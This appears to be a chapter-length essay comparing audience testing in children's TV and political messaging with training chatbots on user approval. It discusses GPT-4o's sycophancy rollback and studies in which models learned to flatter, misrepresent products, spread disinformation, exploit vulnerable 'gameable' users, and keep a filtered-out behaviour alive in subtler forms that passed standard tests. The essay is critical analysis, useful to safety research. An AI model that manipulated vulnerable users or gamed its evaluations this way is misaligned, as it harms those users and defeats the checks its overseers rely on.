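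Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experienced staff who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. Its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process either.

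The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and vague unease among its testers. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs votes, which had also been used in the training reward. If people reward flattery during training, other people from the same public will probably reward it in the test. Hallonquist and Suchman's radio revisions had the same limitation, because the same instrument was used to guide the changes and to score them.

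OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
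- It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of. It may do little for someone who stays happy with bad advice for months, because long-term satisfaction still measures how users react. The promise to block a launch on testers' judgement addresses the April failure more directly, but it depends on managers' willingness to delay a model that users like.

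### How the two arrangements differed

| | *Sesame Street* | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Detailed goals, set before the pilots | A public guide to model behaviour, which discouraged sycophancy |
| Reaction signal | Children's gaze | Thumbs votes, side-by-side choices and usage |
| Test of the purpose | Questions about what children understood | No release test for sycophancy |
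| Response to conflicting evidence | Connell shelved films that held attention | OpenAI released a model that testers had doubts about |
| Outside check | ETS tested learning in the first two seasons | Outside attack-testing for frontier models and risky new features |
| Correction | Revised scripts, sometimes a season later | Withdrawal within days |

OpenAI had written down that its models should not be sycophantic, but when it made its decision, it had no test to show whether the model met that standard. Similarly, the workshop often stated its hope of helping poor children catch up but never turned it into a precise goal.

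The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in some respects. The workshop spent 18 months preparing before its first broadcast, while OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in less than a year. Checking whether a child can name a letter is also much easier than checking whether a chatbot has agreed too readily, since agreement is often correct. OpenAI reversed its mistake far faster than a broadcaster could have, because it could replace the model for everyone at once.

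Few people object when educators decide that a four-year-old should learn to count, but ChatGPT's users are mostly pursuing goals of their own, and a company that discounts what they say they like could become paternalistic. That risk is a good reason to keep collecting their votes. But a person who asks whether a business plan is sound has already stated a purpose, and a developer can test whether the model's answer serves it without imposing values on the user.

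OpenAI also found that its tests had not kept up with a change in ChatGPT's purpose. It wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. The workshop had a narrower audience and narrower goals, so it was less likely to be surprised by such a change.

### From pleasing users to pleasing the grader

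The GPT-4o episode could have happened without the model representing anyone's approval as a goal. Training makes rewarded habits more common, as when it made Meta's chatbot say "bye" more often. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and producing that. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, whether a person, a program or another model.

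A developer could test for this by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things, and then checking whose wishes its answers follow. Flattery in ordinary conversation would not settle the question, because a flattering model could be following the user's wishes, the grader's or neither.

More varied training might even strengthen such a tendency, because it could favour strategies that work across many tasks. An affectionate goodbye may earn approval in a chat but is useless in a coding task, whereas guessing what the grader wants can help in both.

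If so, a developer can't rely on variety alone to prevent the problem. Adding a sycophancy score to the reward may reduce flattery, but it also trains the model to score well on that measure. The developer would still need a separate test not used in training, and would have to be willing to hold back a popular model that failed it.

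## How testing changes what a message says

The makers of *Sesame Street* could check whether children had learned from a film they enjoyed. A political campaign has less reason to make a similar check, because it mostly wants its message to win approval. But testing can still change the message in ways that matter to voters. It may affect the words a politician uses for a policy, the claims they make about it, or the policy itself.

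Luntz uses dials mainly to find words. He told Frontline that the technology was "like an X-ray that gets inside your head", because people react immediately, anonymously and to each phrase. He looks for intensity, which appears as a sharp jump in the line, and cares more about what people feel than what they think. For example, some think tanks wanted to "privatize" part of Social Security, the American state pension. Luntz found that the word frightened older people, so he recommended "personalize" for the same proposal. By his account, the think tanks refused because they felt the new word undersold their idea.

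### From a dial session to Congress

Luntz's advice on health care is better documented. In April 2009, early in Barack Obama's attempt to reform health insurance, Luntz ran polls and dial sessions to find out how Republicans should oppose it. He put the results into a 28-page memo that soon leaked to Politico, according to Time's *How Republicans Should Talk About Health Care*. In *The Language of Healthcare 2009*, Luntz (2009) promised his readers "exactly what they want to hear", where "they" meant the public.

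The text, which a blogger posted as *Frank Luntz's new healthcare playbook for GOP* (2009), shows how finely Luntz compared words. He ranked "politicians" above "bureaucrats", "Washington" above "government" and "takeover" above "control". He explained that takeovers, like coups, led to dictators and a loss of freedom. He gave no scores for these rankings, but he did for "rationing". When he asked people which two phrases frightened them most, 43.9 per cent chose "healthcare rationing", more than chose any other phrase. But when he asked which of eight consequences would scare people more, only 14 per cent chose rationing, while 43 per cent chose the government deciding "what treatment I can or can't have". Luntz remarked that this was rationing under a better name. He advised Republicans to talk about long waits and refused treatment instead of saying "rationing".

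Testing also eliminated whole arguments. Economic points had failed in every test, so Luntz told Republicans to stop talking about competition and the free market. He advised them to admit that there was a crisis and to attack insurance companies almost as hard as they attacked Washington. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 61.8 per cent wanted "patient-centered" health care and 20.3 per cent wanted "free market" health care. But the first label could describe almost any system, so the poll is weak evidence of which system people would choose.

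Some of his questions strongly favored one answer. He urged Republicans to ask town-hall audiences whether they would rather pay today's costs for today's care, or pay less and perhaps wait months for treatment. The question assumes that cheaper care would mean long delays, which was the point in dispute.

In the first week of May, Luntz presented the strategy to House Republicans. *Will Republicans Work with Democrats for Health Care Reform?* (2009), a press release from the office of Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, quotes Luntz as telling them "you can kill what they're trying to do". By mid-June, Senator Lamar Alexander was warning of a "Washington takeover". He claimed the phrase was coming from the Obama administration, although Obama had dismissed talk of government takeovers as fear-mongering (Media Matters, 2009).

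The version that spread furthest was "government takeover", which Luntz had also recommended. Holan and Adair (2010), in *PolitiFact's Lie of the Year*, found it more than 90 times on the website of John Boehner, the House Republican leader, and more than 200 times on the Republican National Committee's. Boehner used it five times in one television interview without being challenged. Luntz had recommended this kind of repetition when he told Frontline that an audience first hears a message at about the time the speaker is sick of it.

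PolitiFact chose the phrase as its Lie of the Year because the law that passed in March 2010 relied largely on private insurers. Democrats had dropped the "public option", a government-run plan that would have competed with those insurers. Boehner's office stood by the phrase, and other Republicans pointed out that the law increased regulation and required people to buy insurance. Those provisions fell well short of a takeover. The dial groups had reacted to the words almost a year before the law existed, so their readings could not show whether the words described it. The readings also gave Republicans no reason to drop the phrase when the bill changed.

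Republicans had already used the phrase widely against Bill Clinton's health plan in the early 1990s, so Luntz didn't invent it. He insisted that any figures comparing American cure rates with those abroad be accurate, and the reason he gave was that such facts would move people. Holan and Adair therefore go slightly too far when they write that the memo doesn't address accuracy.

Democrats tested their language too. In June 2009 the pollster Celinda Lake and a liberal group, the Herndon Alliance, published advice based on an online survey in which 1,200 people used dials to rate phrases from both sides. According to KFF Health News' *War Of Words On Health Reform*, they recommended the phrases "peace of mind" and "an American solution".

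### Whether the words changed opinion

In March 2010, 53 per cent of people in a Bloomberg poll agreed that the proposed overhaul amounted to a government takeover. Luntz credited the word "takeover" with turning the public against reform. But nobody had randomly exposed some voters to the word and not others, and many people would have opposed the plan anyway.

Researchers have tested "death tax" more directly. The term had existed for decades before campaigners revived it in the 1990s, according to *Wealth And Our Commonwealth*, a book that argues for keeping the estate tax. The American Prospect's *Meet Mr. Death* reports that Luntz found in polling that the term caused more resentment than "estate tax" or "inheritance tax". He told Republicans about the finding, put the phrase in their 1994 manifesto, the Contract with America, and suggested they hold press conferences at a local mortuary.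 By 2000, CNN was using the term in news coverage.

In 2002 the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, randomly assigned people to be asked about either the "death tax" or the "estate tax". The tax was broadly unpopular under both names, and opinions did not differ significantly, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Framing massively overrated* (2014). Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008) cites the same experiment as evidence against the view that clever phrasing had persuaded the public to oppose the tax.

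Other polls suggest a larger effect. Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'* reports that Luntz found a 10-point difference between the names, and that a later Ipsos/NPR poll found 66 per cent opposed to the estate tax and 78 per cent to the death tax. The effect may have grown as the phrase became a party slogan, but this is a guess. Even the larger figure doesn't support Luntz's claim to Frontline that the public wouldn't support abolishing the tax until he renamed it, because he had written in a memo that a narrow majority would repeal it under the old name.

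The choice of question may have mattered more than the name. In *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax*, Birney, Graetz and Shapiro (2006) found overwhelming apparent support for repeal when pollsters presented it as a matter of fairness, but majorities preferred to reform the tax when pollsters presented repeal as one priority among others. Some of the support came from people who misjudged how repeal would affect them. *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, Graetz and Shapiro's longer account of the campaign, gives more weight to the fact that opponents of the tax were the only people in Washington making passionate moral arguments about it.

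### Do politicians change their words or their positions?

Luntz wanted to defend the electricity company's policy without changing it. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Jacobs and Shapiro argued that American politicians generally used opinion research this way, and called the practice "crafted talk". They argued that since the 1970s politicians had depended more on activists and donors, who wanted particular policies. Politicians therefore settled on their policies first, then used polls and focus groups to find words that would win over everyone else. Luntz and Clinton's pollster Dick Morris had both said much the same about their own work.

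Jacobs and Shapiro based their argument on Clinton's health reform of 1993–94 and the Republican programme of 1995–96. In both cases, leaders kept pursuing unpopular policies because they trusted their tested language to persuade the public. The language often failed to do so, and support for Clinton's plan fell by about 20 percentage points in under a year. Crafted talk worked better for opponents, who only needed to make people uneasy about change. The 2009 campaign against Obama's plan fits this pattern, although the law still passed.

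They allowed for exceptions, mostly just before presidential elections, such as the 1996 minimum wage increase. In *Guise and Pols*, published in The American Prospect, the opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich accepted most of their analysis but objected that voters often have no settled view of a complicated policy until politicians offer them choices. If so, it is hard to tell whether a politician has followed public opinion or helped to create it.

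Ronald Reagan's presidency offers evidence for both sides. His pollster, Richard Wirthlin, surveyed voters for him from 1968 until Reagan left office in January 1989. The Online Archive of California's *Richard Wirthlin papers, 1967-2005* calls his White House work the most comprehensive programme of opinion research any president has undertaken. It included a Political Information System (PINS) and "PulseLines", traces of audience reactions to speeches. *The invention of 'quantifiably safe Rhetoric'*, a study of Reagan's second term, argues that such tools let presidents build speeches from language they could measure for safety in advance.

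Wirthlin's surveys may also have influenced what Reagan did. Murray's *Private Polls and Presidential Policymaking* compares the surveys from 1981 to 1983 with Reagan's actions on 129 issues through 1984. On domestic issues that attracted media coverage and had one highly popular position, the administration sided with the public more than 70 per cent of the time. It promoted conservative ideas that suited the public mood and avoided some that activists wanted but most people strongly opposed. Murray accepts that presidents craft what they say, but concludes that public opinion still constrains them. The comparison can't prove that the surveys caused these choices, since Reagan could have learned what was popular from the newspapers.

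A better test later became possible when Malte Spitz, a German Green politician, sued and forced the government to release its confidential opinion research. He and two journalists copied 125 reports, totaling more than 10,000 pages, that the government's press office had sent to Angela Merkel and her cabinet between 2009 and 2013. *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* (Hager and Hilbig, 2020) compared these reports with more than 20,000 government speeches, articles and press releases.

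Their design relied on timing. Tendering rules and fieldwork made it hard to control the exact day a report arrived, and arrivals did not cluster before elections or parliamentary sessions. Statements made just before and just after a report should therefore be similar in other respects. Hager and Hilbig fitted one trend line to the statements before each report and another to those after it:

Y = a + τE + b₁X + b₂XE + error

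X is the number of days since the report, and E is 1 for statements made after it and 0 for those made before. Y is the similarity or agreement between the statement and the report, and τ is the jump in Y when the report arrives.

They first measured whether ministers used more of the reports' vocabulary, using cosine similarity, which compares how often words appear in two texts. It is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Similarity rose by 0.014 from an average of about 0.13, but only when a statement and a report covered the same broad topic. In ministers' parliamentary speeches, it rose by 0.036 after adjustment for other differences. For opposition politicians, who had not seen the reports, it rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant. However, the difference between the two increases is too uncertain to rule out that both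 groups were partly reacting to the same news.

Research assistants then rated each statement's agreement with majority opinion from −3 to +3, without knowing whether it came before or after the report. Agreement rose by 0.2 points in the 214 pairs close enough in time to compare. A rise of this size could mean that one statement in five moved by one point. The rise was 0.19 on less prominent topics and 0.13 on prominent ones. Hager and Hilbig suggest that ministers change position mainly on less prominent topics, but with so few statements the difference could easily be chance.

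Their example of a changed position is also weak. Six days after a report that Germans were worried about energy prices, the government announced that Merkel sympathised with those worries. The announcement committed her to nothing, so Jacobs and Shapiro could reasonably call it crafted talk. The German study shows that opinion research can change what politicians say they believe, but it did not measure their actions.

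The two accounts lead to different predictions for AI. When a company trains a model to sell a product, the product stays fixed, like the policies in Jacobs and Shapiro's account. The model's claims about the product are likely to change, so a tester would need to compare them with the facts. A general chatbot often has no position to defend, so its answers may move towards whatever its users already believe, much as the German ministers' statements moved towards majority opinion. GPT-4o's sycophancy was closer to this second pattern. A tester could look for this pattern by having users with opposing views ask the same factual question.

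Convictions and party activists also limit how far politicians shift their positions to please an audience. The only such limits on a model are those its developer builds in, such as a reward for accuracy or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### What campaigns gain from experiments

Dials and polls record what people think of a message, which may differ from how much it persuades them. Campaigns can measure persuasion with a randomized experiment. They show an advertisement to some people and something unrelated to others, then ask everyone whom they support. The difference between the groups estimates the advertisement's effect.

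*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. The team had the company's complete archive, so the results did not depend on which experiments had been published. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, by margins that were small but large enough to matter.

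Small differences between advertisements can be worth finding. Suppose a campaign's advertisements raise support by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the campaign makes five and a perfect test identifies the best, that one will raise support by about 3.2 points on average. If random error in the test is as large as the real differences, the apparent winner will still raise support by about 2.8 points on average, or about 40 per cent more than the average advertisement with the same airtime. Campaigns that can afford more airtime gain more from this, so testing can increase their advantage.

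Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive had limited success in predicting the results, and their accuracy depended on the context. This is a reason to doubt general rules like "Individualize. Personalize. Humanize." from Luntz's memo. His advice may have suited the 2009 health debate but not the next one. The finding also suggests that a reward model trained on reactions to one campaign could be a poor guide to another. A developer would have to keep testing with new audiences, as the campaigns did.

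### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They told the models to stay faithful to the source material.

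A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, who read two messages about the same item, commented on both and picked one. The characters came from a collection that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so they were not a representative sample of voters or shoppers.

El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these reactions. In the first, they kept the message that most characters preferred, discarded the other and trained the model to make the winner more likely. The training minimises

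L = −E[log π(m | a)]

where a is the source item, m is the winning message with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π is the probability the model gives to m. The second method also trained the model to predict the 20 characters' comments. One training run took an hour or two on a single processor.

Training usually made the messages more popular. With either method, the trained Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Its campaign statements won 54 to 55 per cent of the time. Qwen's posts won 55 per cent of the time with the first method and 57.5 per cent with the second, but its sales pitches barely improved.

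El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check the messages for problems. The table shows the percentage it flagged. The last column compares the second method with the untrained model.

| Problem | Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +14.0% |
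| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +8.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +39.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +188.6% |
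| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −28.9% |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase, although several of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57 per cent with the first method, or about five more pitches in 1,024. The checker was too inconsistent to measure such a change precisely. On the same untrained pitches, it gave a rate of 0.68 per cent in one run and 0.98 per cent in another.

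The largest increase, in Qwen's disinformation on social media, is more convincing. It rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Yet Llama's rate fell from about 80 posts to 57 while its posts became more popular. A model can therefore become more popular with this audience without inventing more figures, at least if its rate of disinformation starts high.

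The labels are imprecise. The checker counted any number missing from the source as "disinformation", so it would flag a true figure the model had learned in training and miss a false claim without a number. It counted phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people" as "populism", though a candidate may use them sincerely. The misrepresentation check came closer to measuring ordinary deception. For example, one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

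El and Zou compared the checker with human judgement on 100 messages, ten flagged and ten unflagged for each problem. Agreement was good except on unsafe encouragement. But ten unflagged messages are too few to tell whether the checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. An error rate that small could account for all of Qwen's original misrepresentation.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama trained with the first method and the rise from Llama trained with the second. With the first method, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from one model trained in one way.

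El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in popularity were similar to those with the first audience or larger. Averaged over both models and both methods, populist language rose by 19.3 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change, unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent, and social media disinformation rose by 9.2 per cent, far less than the 71.1 per cent average with the first audience. So the side effects depended heavily on the audience the model was optimized for. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that what works in one setting may not work in another.

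El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's taste by showing 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to its score with the simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that the gain carried over to real people, although the published significance test overstates the certainty by treating 925 answers from 38 people as independent.

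The human check does not show that people preferred deception. The checker flagged only 2.6 per cent of this model's pitches, so about one of the 49 would be expected to contain a misrepresentation. People must have preferred most of the winning pitches for other reasons, such as livelier writing. El and Zou also did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so it is unclear how much of the increase in problems came from pursuing popularity and how much from any further training. Qwen's results also leave this unclear, because its sales pitches misrepresented products more often but became hardly any more popular.

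The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that telling a model to stay faithful to its source did not prevent these problems. The instruction failed because the training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, and nobody checked the winning messages for accuracy first. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might do some of that checking by using what they already know to reject false claims. But a shopper who has never seen the watch case would not know that the silicone was invented.

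### Chatbots trained to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion with real people on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 19 language models, some specially trained to persuade, argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. The experiments tracked how far people's views moved, which measures persuasion more directly than asking which of two messages they prefer.

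Training models for persuasion made them as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them as much as 27 per cent more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the models larger. The methods worked largely by getting models to put more information into their arguments. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy.

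This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. A model that produces as many facts as possible may run out of true ones, and the number of claims may impress listeners. Either way, some people will have changed their minds partly on the basis of false information. Jacobs and Shapiro define manipulation as leading people to opinions they wouldn't hold if they knew the best available information. By that standard, a chatbot can manipulate people even if no one designed it to deceive them. A developer who measured only how far opinions moved would count those cases as successes.

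## From the average audience to the individual user

Everyone who watches a televised speech hears the same words, so the pollster testing it looks for words that raise the average rating. If a line delights five people in a dial group of 30 and annoys the other 25, the average falls and the speechwriter cuts the line. This limits how far a speech can exploit a weakness that only a few listeners have. A chatbot writes a separate reply to each person, so it can give those five what delights them without annoying anyone else.

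The group average never gave complete protection. A campaign could test a message on one kind of voter and send it only to those voters, although each extra version needed another session. Averaging also doesn't stop a harmful message that most people like.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can answer either honestly or with flattery. Most of its users (98 per cent) approve of an honest reply with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.3. The other 2 per cent are vulnerable to flattery, and approve of an honest reply with probability 0.2 and a flattering one with probability 0.9.

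| Strategy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty to everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Flattery to everyone | 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Flattery only to the 2 per cent | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

If a chatbot must use the same style with everyone, honesty earns much higher average approval than flattery. If it can treat users differently, it scores highest by flattering only the vulnerable 2 per cent and being honest with the rest. This raises average approval by only 0.014, but it changes every reply the vulnerable users receive.

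Ordinary testing would probably miss this. About 55 per cent of 30-person dial groups would include nobody from the vulnerable 2 per cent. An A/B test would need roughly 13,000 ratings per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The company would then record the difference as an improvement.

The chatbot doesn't have to identify vulnerable users with certainty either. If p is the probability that a user is vulnerable, flattery earns more approval when

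0.3(1 − p) + 0.9p > 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p

which is true whenever p is above about 0.42. Suppose 80 per cent of vulnerable users tell the chatbot that nobody else understands them, and 2 per cent of other users do. Someone who writes this has a 45 per cent chance of being vulnerable. Training would therefore favour flattering everyone who writes it, even though most of them would prefer honesty.

### Training on simulated users

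Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested in four settings whether training on users' ratings produces this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users and rate the replies.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
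|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

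In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the software labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those labels with KTO and used the new version in the next round. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

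At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The model received a short description of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say these users were gullible.

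Part of the explanation may be how the software chose its training examples. Each round produced 160 conversations, but only the ten best and ten worst were used for training (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*). If 2 per cent of users were gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve them. If those three received the highest ratings, they would make up three of the ten positive examples.

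Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model nearly always wrote that its harmful replies were good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and a developer who relied on it to detect manipulation could be wrongly reassured.

### Tests that missed it and fixes that backfired

The researchers ran the trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and they matched the original model's when only 2 per cent of users during training had been gameable. These scores are also averages, and the tests contain few messages like those from vulnerable users, so a model that misbehaves only with those users can pass.

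One attempted fix, mixing existing safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem had gone away.

The other fix was to have GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This is harder to catch because such remarks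 can be reasonable. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Judges recognised overt harm when they examined a trained model's replies to the kind of users it was trained with. But usually only the developer has access to conversations with those users, so an outside tester could not easily repeat the check.

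The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues consider the simulated users' ratings plausible for a minority of real people, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. Chatbots are not given a written character description of each real user, although one that remembers past conversations may have something similar. The models were also trained mainly on user approval, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined users' reactions with other rewards. The experiment therefore shows that such targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but not how often commercial training causes it.

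Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Training on the reactions of the person in the conversation removes that protection.

### Larger and newer models

Williams and colleagues also found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs and colleagues then trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. They measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to others.

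Larger models were safer in the therapy setting, where the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84. In the advice and politics settings, larger models exploited gameable users more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. In the therapy setting, the model was told that it was a therapist and given a description of the user's vulnerability. In the advice setting, it had to infer from a message's tone that the user wanted validation. When the researchers made the advice chatbot a therapist, gave it the same explicit descriptions, and removed the differences in tone, larger models no longer did more harm. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle cues.

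Safety training explained much of the protection in the therapy setting. Two seven-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots. Good behaviour at the start was a poor predictor of later behaviour. Three Qwen models initially treated the two kinds of user alike, but the four-billion-parameter model ended up worse than the two smaller ones. Most safety tests also failed to predict which models would become exploitative. The models were mostly older and half of the users were gameable, so these results don't show whether a large model would target a rare group.

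In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of experiment to test 15 current models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash, as advisers to a company's customers. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden goal, but when given the goal, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

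Each message from a vulnerable customer had a matching version that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open models, the hidden goal increased exploitation of the customer's situation by 6.7 percentage points more for customers in distress than for their matching customers, and by 10.4 points more for those short of money. Customers who said they understood little were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, so the models did not target every weakness.

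Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. The experiment involved no training on reactions, so it doesn't show that users' ratings caused the behaviour. But many current models can already use a customer's troubles as a sales argument, so training on reactions could make this more frequent without having to teach it.

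Customers may not notice that an AI is manipulating them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with hidden goals raised the odds of participants choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured people's beliefs and decisions in Britain, India and the United States. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

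### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model classified each conversation by whether it could leave the user with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or important personal decisions. The researchers called this disempowerment "potential" because they usually could not see what happened to the user afterwards.

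Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The overall average also combines topics with very different rates. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

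The risk also rose with the user's vulnerability. Someone in a crisis is more likely to ask for reassurance or a decision, so this doesn't mean that Claude had learned to target vulnerable people. In the conversations that risked leaving users with false beliefs, users often asked for validation, received it and then built on it. Some believed they were victims of a conspiracy, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof.

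The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, often with signs of regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but relying on them may reward harm that goes unnoticed.

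These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People may also value being told what to do, and such direction is not always bad for them.

Sharma and colleagues separately tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model had more replies to pick from. Its other training aims may have offset users' preference for such answers, but they did not make it reliably favour less disempowering ones.

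Developers have run into related problems with user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward. The share of positive ratings differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so such a model could score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. After a failed experiment, the team used the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies.

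### Flattery that most people like

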